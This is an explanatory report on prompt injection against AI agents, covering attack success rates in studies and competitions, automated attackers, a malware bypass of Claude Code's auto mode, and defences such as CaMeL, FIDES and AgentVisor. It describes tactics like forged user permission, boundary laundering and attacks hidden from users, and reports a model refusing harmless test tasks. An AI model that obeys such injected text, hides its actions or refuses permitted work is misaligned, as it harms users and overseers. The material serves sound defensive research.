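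The experiments in the same paper use an email assistant whose user has asked it only to read or summarise messages. An attack succeeds if the assistant sends an email anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the attacks against an assistant running on the same model and revised them after each failure. It had up to three series of 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for unrevised emails. The first email was enough in 61.4 per cent of cases. The best of these emails also worked on other companies' models without further changes, in 63.3 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

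These models are much newer than those in the ConVerse tests, and the result shows how much an attacker gains from persistence. But the most common successful tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user, and a mail system can in principle check whether the user sent it. The assistant also had instructions to act without asking the user first when it judged an action appropriate.

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether a plausible reason alone is enough. Its rules allowed the attacker to argue, for example, that inaction would harm the user, but not to forge quotations or claim that anyone had already agreed. Such attacks rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rules, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the figure as qualitative. The evidence that forged permission fools current models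 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that argument alone does.

Some existing defences do badly against both. Two of Meta's injection filters could barely distinguish emails that falsely claimed the user's permission from otherwise identical emails that did not, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Developers trained these filters to find phrases that override an assistant's instructions, and the emails contained none. SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama with extra training against injections, sent an unauthorised reply to 88 per cent of the emails that claimed permission, compared with 54 per cent for the ordinary Llama model. The extra training may have taught the model to ignore a familiar style of attack without teaching it to check what its user had allowed.

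Two further tests involved no attacker. In the first, a user delegated one kind of job to an assistant, and the person it was helping later asked for something outside that job. Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9 per cent of the time when this was the first request, but only 7 per cent after a history of legitimate ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent. The second test put an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider in the same email thread. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the principal added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12 per cent and the others' to zero.

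An assistant that acts on claims it cannot check will sometimes act on false ones, but how often depends heavily on the model, what it can verify and how clearly its principal has set the limits. An attacker may also exploit some of the remedies. For example, a long history of innocent requests helps an assistant recognise an odd one, but a patient attacker can supply that history.

### Where bargaining ends and manipulation begins

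A seller's agent can open with a high price, keep its lowest price secret, praise its product and threaten to walk away. People expect these tactics from a human seller, and a competent buyer's assistant should expect them too. Inventing a safety rule or a scandal about a rival, however, is manipulation, like the false refund in Schlichtkrull's flight example.

Much of the upselling in Gomaa and colleagues' benchmark is harder to classify. In one example, a user wants a home with an office, a workshop and family features, within a budget. The seller's agent picks a house for 825,000 Canadian dollars, near the top of the budget, and adds a premium management service and luxury travel services, saying they suit a technology professional. The house is a fair suggestion. Nobody asked for the travel services, but human salespeople often offer unwanted extras, and a buyer can say no. Gomaa and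 colleagues count the package as an attack because it goes against the user's preferences, but it could as easily be called ordinary selling to an assistant that makes poor purchases.

The same difficulty arises with questions. A seller may ask openly what a buyer can afford, which is bargaining, or invent a legal requirement to get the answer, which is manipulation. Either way, the buyer's assistant weakens the buyer's position if it answers in full. One couple's email in the benchmark lists both salaries, savings of 145,000 Canadian dollars and a 25,000-dollar contribution from the wife's parents, all of which would help a seller set a price. An assistant should withhold such figures even from an honest seller, so it can often protect the buyer without deciding whether the seller is manipulating it.

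Other tactics influence a buyer's agent without lying to it or giving it a reason to buy. If models favour the first offer or the longest description, a seller can reply instantly or pad its agent card by repeating the same description three times. A quick reply has some value to a buyer, but the repetition has none. It works only because of a quirk in the model that the buyer would want to correct, so it is closer to manipulation, even though every word may be true.

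A workable test is whether a principal who read the whole exchange would accept both the deal and how the seller's agent obtained it. Honest haggling passes even when the buyer pays more than they hoped. The ten shares in the smuggling demonstration and the cancelled sports cover both fail. The test works less well when the principal never had a clear preference, which is common when people delegate a task in a sentence or two. It is also harder to apply during the negotiation, when the assistant may be unable to find out which of the seller's claims are false. It is easier to apply afterwards, for example in a dispute over whether the purchase binds the buyer.

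## How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time in a public competition. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also has a benchmark of stronger attacks. On that benchmark, a single attack on the same model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

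Researchers can count successes and attempts in different ways. They may count a success as soon as the assistant takes the harmful action, or only if the assistant also hides it from the user. They may count every message as an attempt, or give the attacker 100 messages per scenario and count each scenario as one attempt. The success rate usually rises if the attacker can revise a failed attack, and falls if the developer leaves on the filters that protect the commercial product.

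### The public competition

Gray Swan's competition lasted three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute helped design it. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best, but the website hid the models' names from participants.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8 per cent of submissions and 3.2 per cent of attempts. The published rates use attempts, so a working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

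Gray Swan wrote 41 scenarios. It used four in a trial round and left them out of the published rates.

| Setting | Scenarios | What the agent does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Uses tools for jobs such as shopping, email and home automation | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Reads screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Runs commands and changes code | 2.51% |

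In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as a product review or a comment in a file. In one scenario, a user asked for their urgent emails, and the attacker had to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the assistant's final answer hid this from the user. In most scenarios the attack had to pass both checks, but seven used only the program and two used only the model.

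The need to hide the attack lowered the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the second check. Its overall rate of 8.5 per cent was still the highest. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate because it seldom took the harmful action, and when it did, its answer passed the second check only 24 per cent of the time. An attacker who wants one quick payment may not care whether the victim finds out a minute later, so the published rates are too low for that kind of attack.

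At least one attack succeeded against every model. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks on Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, succeeded 1.0 and 1.3 per cent of the time. Gomaa and colleagues had found that more capable models leaked more private data in conversation, but there was no such pattern in the competition. Models with higher scores on a hard science test were slightly more resistant, though with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the science test, but attacks on it succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time, little more than half the rate for Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

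### Attacks that work on several models

Gray Swan later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. The attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Sonnet 4.5 only 1 per cent of the time. A company therefore gains little by hiding which model its assistant uses, because an attack that beats a strong model will often beat a weaker one without changes. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

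The replayed attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this gap exists because the sample Gray Swan chose included 344 attacks that had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none that participants had developed against Gemini 3 Pro. But the gap is too wide for those 344 attacks to explain all of it.

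### What the competition leaves out

Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan also asked the companies to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without the extra reasoning step that many products use.

But participants could send only one message per attempt. They could revise a failed attack and start again, but they could not build trust over several turns, as the service providers' agents did in the ConVerse tests.

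The models' vulnerability in a single turn may be higher than the rates Dziemian and colleagues report, so their description of these rates as an upper bound is too strong. The rates depend on who took part, and the 50 most active participants carried out about 88 per cent of the attacks. A more skilled group, or one with more time, might have found attacks that these people missed.

### What happens after 200 attempts

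An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can become likely to succeed when the attacker repeats it. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and no attempt affects another, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 200 attempts with a 0.5 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent.

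Real attempts, however, are not independent. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If each attack had only a one-in-200 chance of working, almost none would have succeeded twice. The text of an attack largely determines the result, so an attacker gains little by resending a failed message.

Some tasks are also much harder to attack than others. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Suppose, for simplicity, that the other 24 were impossible to attack and the 13 were equally easy. Each of the 13 would then need a success rate of about 1.4 per cent per attempt to give an average of 0.5 per cent across all 37. An attacker who made 200 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario would have about a 33 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, roughly half what the simple formula predicts.

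Published results for repeated attempts show the same effect. The Opus 4.6 figures come from the report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, which VentureBeat summarises.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
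| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is accurate for ten attempts but inaccurate for 100 or more, as expected if attacks on the easy targets succeed early and attacks on the rest keep failing. Repeated attempts still raised the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from about one in 20 to almost two in three.

An attacker can raise the chance of success by studying each refusal and writing a better message, which the formula does not allow for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker, which revised its emails after each failure, eventually succeeded in nearly every scenario. The 63 per cent figure is therefore only a rough guide, probably too high for someone who resends similar messages to a well-defended assistant and possibly too low for someone who learns quickly.

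### Machines as attackers

Two studies from 2026 measured how well software can find working attacks without a person writing them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks. It combined 20 ordinary tasks with harmful goals to make 80 test cases. One language model wrote an attack, another scored the target's response, and the first used the score to write the next version.

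The attacks succeeded about 45 per cent of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and just under 5 per cent of the time against GPT-5. But the researchers ran the search four times and tested each resulting attack six times, and across all these attempts GPT-5 failed at least once in 30 per cent of the test cases.

That 30 per cent rate was for attacks written to work on many tasks. Attacks tailored to a single task had almost the same average rate against GPT-5 but beat it in only about 14 per cent of the cases, so they worked on fewer tasks but more reliably. The general attacks never worked on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of their search for attacks.

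When GPT-5 wrote the general attacks instead of the smaller GPT-5-mini, their success rate against GPT-5 rose from 0.4 to 4.7 per cent. The rate for tailored attacks rose less, from 2.8 to 4.5 per cent. Better models may therefore make it much easier to write one attack that works on many strangers' assistants, although they should also make the assistants harder to fool.

The attacking models did not always produce a usable attack. With GPT-5-mini, about 47 per cent of searches initially ended in an empty message or a refusal, and some of the attacks it wrote warned the target that they were malicious. The researchers changed the set-up and cut the share of such failures to about 23 per cent, so the attacker's own safety training hinders the attacks only weakly.

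Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a small model to write injections, rewarding it whenever one worked. They tested it on a small version of the injection-resistant SecAlign. Attacks that people had written in advance succeeded 4 to 7 per cent of the time on average. Methods that searched for a new attack in each case reached 11 to 21 per cent. The trained attacker reached 87 per cent with one attempt and 100 per cent with ten.

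Attacks succeeded less often on the harder AgentDojo tasks. Fixed attacks on GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time. The trained attacker succeeded 24 per cent of the time with one attempt and 38 per cent with ten. After the researchers trained it on more varied examples, these rates rose to 52 and 75 per cent.

All of these targets were small or old models, so the rates are a poor guide to how the best current assistants would fare. The contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks matters more. The same defence looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks and useless against adaptive ones, so a low success rate means little unless the attacker had a chance to adapt to the defence. Yin and colleagues also tested seven other defences on a different small model. None both resisted the trained attacker and left the model good at its ordinary work.

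Both teams let their attackers practise on the target and see its responses. An attacker cannot normally watch a stranger's assistant respond, but can often practise on another copy of the same product, as Radware did with ChatGPT. Practice on a different model may help much less. Hofer and colleagues tested strings of mostly meaningless characters that had worked on Qwen3-4B against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the strings succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. The attacks that transferred easily between models in Gray Swan's competition were mostly readable text written by people, which may explain the difference.

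### Why companies' own figures are hard to compare

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Results for Opus 4.6 varied widely between tests. In a restricted coding environment, attackers failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. In a graphical interface, their success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt without those safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A company could truthfully advertise the coding result and still mislead customers who plan to use the model in a graphical interface.

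Later Anthropic models have done better. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 2.6 per cent against Mythos 5, 2.8 per cent against Fable 5 and 5.5 per cent against the older Opus 4.8. All four models faced the same test, so the improvement over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the three newer models are too close to rank. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. In November it released the successor, Mythos 5.2, and Fable 5.2, a version with stronger safeguards.

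These numbers are not directly comparable with a competitor's. A success rate after 15 attempts can't be compared with a rate after one, or a browser test with a coding test. Safeguards also differ between products. For example, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, and a test of the model alone would leave this out. Companies also choose which tests to publish. For a fair ranking, one outside tester would need to test every product with its normal safeguards on, using the same attacks and number of attempts, and let the attacker adapt to each product separately.

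### The dispute over auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of Claude Code. In this mode, an automated check handles most of the approvals that a developer would otherwise give by hand. Before the test results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Willison.

The main evidence comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company Anthropic hired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent succeeded with OpenAI's equivalent check on and 19.03 per cent with it off.

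No successes in 720 attempts is a good result, but the true rate may still be above zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate as high as about 0.4 per cent could still produce no successes one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once. But the 720 attempts were not independent, because each scenario appeared ten times. If the ten repeats always gave the same result, there were effectively only 72 tests, and the true rate could be as high as 4 per cent.

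The attackers also had no chance to adapt to the newer models. The test reused unchanged attacks that Trajectory Labs had developed against Opus 4.7, an older model. Anthropic discloses this and adds that the test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser products. It also says that OpenAI had since updated its automated check.

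The zero result is mostly due to the models, so the test shows little about auto mode itself. With auto mode off and no approvals required, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left almost nothing for auto mode to improve.

Another test in the same announcement was harder for the automated check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks included more than injections, and Anthropic says they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. These rates measure the check alone, whereas attacks in the Trajectory Labs test also had to get past the model.

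On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Claude Code downloaded and unpacked a file archive, then ran an ordinary-looking program that loaded hostile code from the archive (Willison, 2026). In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to run a command that would have stopped it, but auto mode blocked the command.

Willison gives Rehberger's success rate as 80 per cent. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the full results: the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The exact rate hardly matters here, because even one success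 shows that the attack is possible.

Rehberger's demonstration does not disprove Anthropic's figure of zero, which covers 72 scenarios that used hostile text to try to redirect the model. His attack instead got Claude to run code in a folder where an attacker had been able to plant a file. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed an instruction from the website.

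But whether an attack counts as an injection matters little to a developer whose computer is running malware. Anthropic had presented auto mode as a general protection against harmful actions, so an attack that gets past it counts against that claim either way. Anthropic's announcement did say that auto mode does not eliminate risk and that people should still review high-stakes changes themselves.

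### How often assistants meet an attack

A success rate is the chance that an attack works once an assistant has read it. Estimating how often people are harmed also requires knowing how often their assistants read attacks, and there is much less evidence on that. Google's scan of archived web pages and Microsoft's count of planted recommendations both found real attempts, but neither shows what share of the material an assistant reads is hostile.

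Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates are not estimates of how often attacks happen in real use, but note that an agent may process thousands of outside items a day. If a company's assistants read 200 hostile messages in a year, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, the company should expect one successful attack a year on average. Most of today's crude injections probably succeed less often than that. An attacking agent that writes to one person's assistant all day could send 200 messages before anyone notices, and could adapt each message using what it learned from the last.

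## Provenance checks and the tracking of who said what

A provenance check examines where a message, a value or a piece of software came from before an assistant acts on it. An attacking agent that sends 200 different messages succeeds if the assistant gives one of them more authority than a stranger's message should have. Developers can train the model to take account of sources, use ordinary software around the model to enforce rules about sources, or require agents and publishers to prove who they are.

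### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy". The developer's instructions rank highest, the user's come next, and text from outside sources such as web pages and emails ranks lowest. The models train on examples in which these sources conflict and learn to follow the higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the model should summarise the email and ignore the order.

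*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's SecAlign in the same family of defences. SecAlign's training changes only the model, so a developer can use it without redesigning the assistant. But the training only makes the intended behaviour more likely and doesn't guarantee it, and the model can misjudge a text's rank. The forged user messages in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email tests worked by giving a stranger's text the user's rank.

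Developers can also make the source of a text easier for the model to recognise. A technique called spotlighting marks or encodes outside text before the model reads it. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an assistant running GPT-4o. Spotlighting cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 45 to 0.3 per cent, but the share of tasks the assistant completed when nobody was attacking fell from 85 to 62.5 per cent. Repeating the user's request after the outside text did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but the attack still worked 18 per cent of the time.

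Those attacks were fixed in advance. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, reported that published defences did much worse against adaptive attacks. Chhabra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded half the time against eight defences.

Some researchers have responded by moving the protection out of the model. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues as a reason not to rely on trained behaviour, filters or defensive prompts alone. They prefer rules that ordinary software enforces the same way every time, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

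### The labelling rule

Such rules come from information-flow control, an older method in computer security that labels data and carries the labels along as programs use it. The simplest version labels the principal's request and the developer's instructions as trusted, and anything a stranger could have written as untrusted.

When a model writes something new from several pieces of text, the software cannot reliably tell which of them influenced the result. It therefore assumes the worst, and the new value takes the lowest trust level among its inputs. If the assistant derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then:

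level(*z*) = min(level(*x*), level(*y*))

A summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted.

An action runs only if each of its inputs meets the trust level required for that input. The inputs include the decision to act and details such as the recipient of a message. A developer might require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient for outgoing messages but allow untrusted text in the body, so the assistant can still forward a newsletter.

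Labels can also record who may read something. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both. The software then blocks that text from being sent to anyone else. This limits what an attacker can steal even after an injection has changed the assistant's goal.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose the owner of a small company asks an assistant to pay this month's invoice from a printing firm. The printer's agent has emailed to say that the firm has changed banks, and it gives a new account number. The company's own records contain a purchase order for £4,200 and the printer's old account number. If the assistant tries to pay the new account, the software checks four inputs:

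| Input | Source | Trust level | Level required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Owner's request | Trusted | Trusted | Pass |
| Amount | Purchase order | Trusted | Trusted | Pass |
| Bank account | Email from the printer's agent | Untrusted | Trusted | Fail |
| Payment reference | Invoice | Untrusted | Either | Pass |

One input fails, so the payment does not run. The agent could send a more urgent email or claim that the owner had already approved the change, but the new email would get the same label. Copying the number into the company's records would not help either, as long as the software stores the label with it. A lasting label would also have shown that the false memories in the ElizaOS study came from someone else.

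The assistant can still pay the old account, or hold the payment and ask the owner. But it can't tell from the label whether the printer has changed banks. Honest suppliers sometimes do, and the rule also blocks payments to their new accounts.

A developer could reduce these delays by trusting all authenticated email from known suppliers, but then a thief who took over the printer's mailbox could redirect the payment. A safer rule would let the printer's emails set some values, such as a delivery date, but not the bank account.

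The table also assumes that developers have kept the stranger's text away from the model that makes the decisions. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads the email and then decides what to do. Under the labelling rule, every decision it makes after that is untrusted, including the decision to pay an invoice that its principal asked it to pay. Without this separation, the assistant would become almost useless after opening its first email.

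### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, does this by dividing the work between two models. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025, building on a design that Willison had proposed two years earlier. It would handle the invoice roughly like this:

1. The planning model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the details, look up the purchase order and make the payment.
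2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email as a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to understand the email, it calls a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an account number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything the program derives from it.
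5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses it.

An order in the email to forward the owner's mailbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the email cannot add one. The new account number could still get through, because paying the invoice was always part of the plan and the quarantined model may have copied the number from the email correctly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models protects the plan, while the labels and the policy protect the data that passes through it. CaMeL would therefore stop the invoice fraud only with a suitable policy in place.

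CaMeL's main limitation is that the planning model has to write the whole program before it receives any data. The program can include alternatives, such as what to do if the invoice is missing, but it cannot handle a case the planning model did not include. The developer also has to specify each tool's output format in advance.

The tracking also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two, both summarised by Peters-Gill and colleagues. If an untrusted email determines whether a program changes a value, the value depends on the email even when it stays the same, but CaMeL's interpreter may still label that value trusted. Private information can also leak through the pattern of failures when CaMeL retries a program. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a formally verified interpreter but have tested it only on banking tasks. They found that some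 kinds of task required weaker defences, and their system makes the developer state each exception explicitly.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that its protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator included the summary in its request to a third agent that handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the extra email to its plan.

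The researchers call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that it can arise in any hierarchy of two or more agents that has a tool returning untrusted data, provided that the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a request to another. In any such hierarchy, some legitimate instruction will let the untrusted data shape an agent's plan.

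Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if any of their text depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. The orchestrator can therefore tell the messaging agent to send Julie the enclosed text without showing that text to the model that plans the sending.

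To test this, the researchers adapted the AgentDojo tasks so that an orchestrator had to share them among two to four specialist agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The columns for completed tasks come from separate runs without attacks.

| Model | Attacks succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
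|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The task figures for Fable 5 leave out 52 of the 97 tasks. The model refused these tasks even though they were harmless, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

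These figures suggest that CaMeL does more harm than good for the two newest models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without the defense, and multi-CaMeL lowered its task completion rate by about 20 percentage points. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general resistance. A developer who accepts the lower completion rate gets protection against attacks that nobody has written yet.

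The performance loss also varies by task. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered performance by only 8 points for GPT-5.5 but by about 20 for Fable 5. Stronger models generally lose less, but not always.

The researchers ran all these tests without a data policy. The zero therefore means that no attack changed an agent's plan, and the set-up would not have stopped the printer's new account number. The proof that multi-CaMeL works also covers only hierarchies in which one agent gives tasks to others, not two agents that negotiate as equals for different people. An assistant in that position can put everything the other agent writes in the data part, but it then needs a safe way to answer the other agent's questions.

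### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that hides a tool's result in a variable only if the result would lower the trust level of the planning model's context. The model can open the variable later if it has to read the untrusted text, but this lowers the trust level of its context, and the software then refuses any action that requires a trusted decision.

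Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The next step depends on what the emails contain, so a plan that ignores them won't work. FIDES can proceed as follows:

1. It fetches the emails and hides their text in a variable.
2. It asks an isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, and accepts only yes or no as an answer.
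3. It shows that answer to the planning model.
4. If the answer is yes, it has the isolated model extract the details into another variable and passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

An attacker can make the isolated model give the wrong answer but can't fit an instruction into a yes or a no, so the developer can decide that such an answer is safe enough to act on. The worst result here is a false meeting in the calendar, which would be a nuisance. A yes-or-no answer that decided whether to release a payment would need more care.

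Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without restricting the isolated model's answers in this way. Of the attacks they ran, 152 succeeded against an ordinary assistant with no checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none succeeded with the rules on. Hiding the text therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the rules stopped the remaining 21.

The zero depends on how the researchers labelled data and counted successes. They labelled a type of data untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels fitted the attacks perfectly. A developer labelling a real mailbox has to guess where an attack might appear. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers set these aside after reading the logs. Across the systems they tested, the cases they set aside included actions that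 the software had blocked, actions that the rules allowed, and attacks that only altered text.

The rules don't cover attacks that alter text, which is a serious gap for people who rely on summaries. They treat a reply to the user as harmless, so a hostile email can still distort a summary or leave it empty. Given the invoice email that Barracuda described, FIDES would stop the assistant from changing the supplier's bank details itself, but not necessarily from telling an employee to change them.

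The rules also made the assistants less useful, as these task completion rates without attacks show:

| Type of task | Ordinary assistant, no rules | Ordinary assistant, with rules | FIDES, with rules | Share of tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
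| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES did better than an ordinary assistant under the same rules, except on travel tasks, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel figure from 41 to 68 per cent.

A better model cannot recover all of the lost banking tasks. Many of them ask the assistant to follow instructions in a file, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these by design because somebody else could have written the file, even though the owner wants the assistant to obey it. An assistant that pays bills or works through bug reports has to act on strangers' text, and labels can't make that safe without preventing some of the work.

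Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that such comparisons exaggerate the loss. The secured assistant has to finish each task without help, whereas many real assistants without these rules already ask a person to approve important actions. A secured assistant can do the same when the rules block a call. Kolluri's team also built a version called Prudentia, which gives the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them unnecessarily. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES.

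### AgentVisor

Instead of tracking labels, AgentVisor uses a second model, the "visor", to check each tool call that the assistant proposes. This loses fewer tasks but gives up the guarantee. Ying and colleagues designed it after noticing that models often recognised an injection when asked about it but still obeyed it while using tools.

The visor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned-up record of earlier steps, but not the original text of the email or web page. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user asked for. If a call fails a check, the visor returns the reason and the assistant can correct the call once.

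AgentVisor's headline results are an attack success rate of 0.65 per cent and a drop of 1.45 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. The drop seems to be an average across tests of direct and indirect injection with GPT-4o. In the indirect tests, the assistant completed 85 per cent of its tasks both with and without AgentVisor. AgentVisor cut the success rate of the strongest indirect attack from 45 to 0.7 per cent, and made ordinary tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

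Without a second chance to correct blocked calls, the assistant completed only 13 per cent of its tasks under indirect attack, compared with 67 per cent when it had one. But AgentVisor runs the corrected call without checking it again, so safety then depends on the assistant having understood the explanation.

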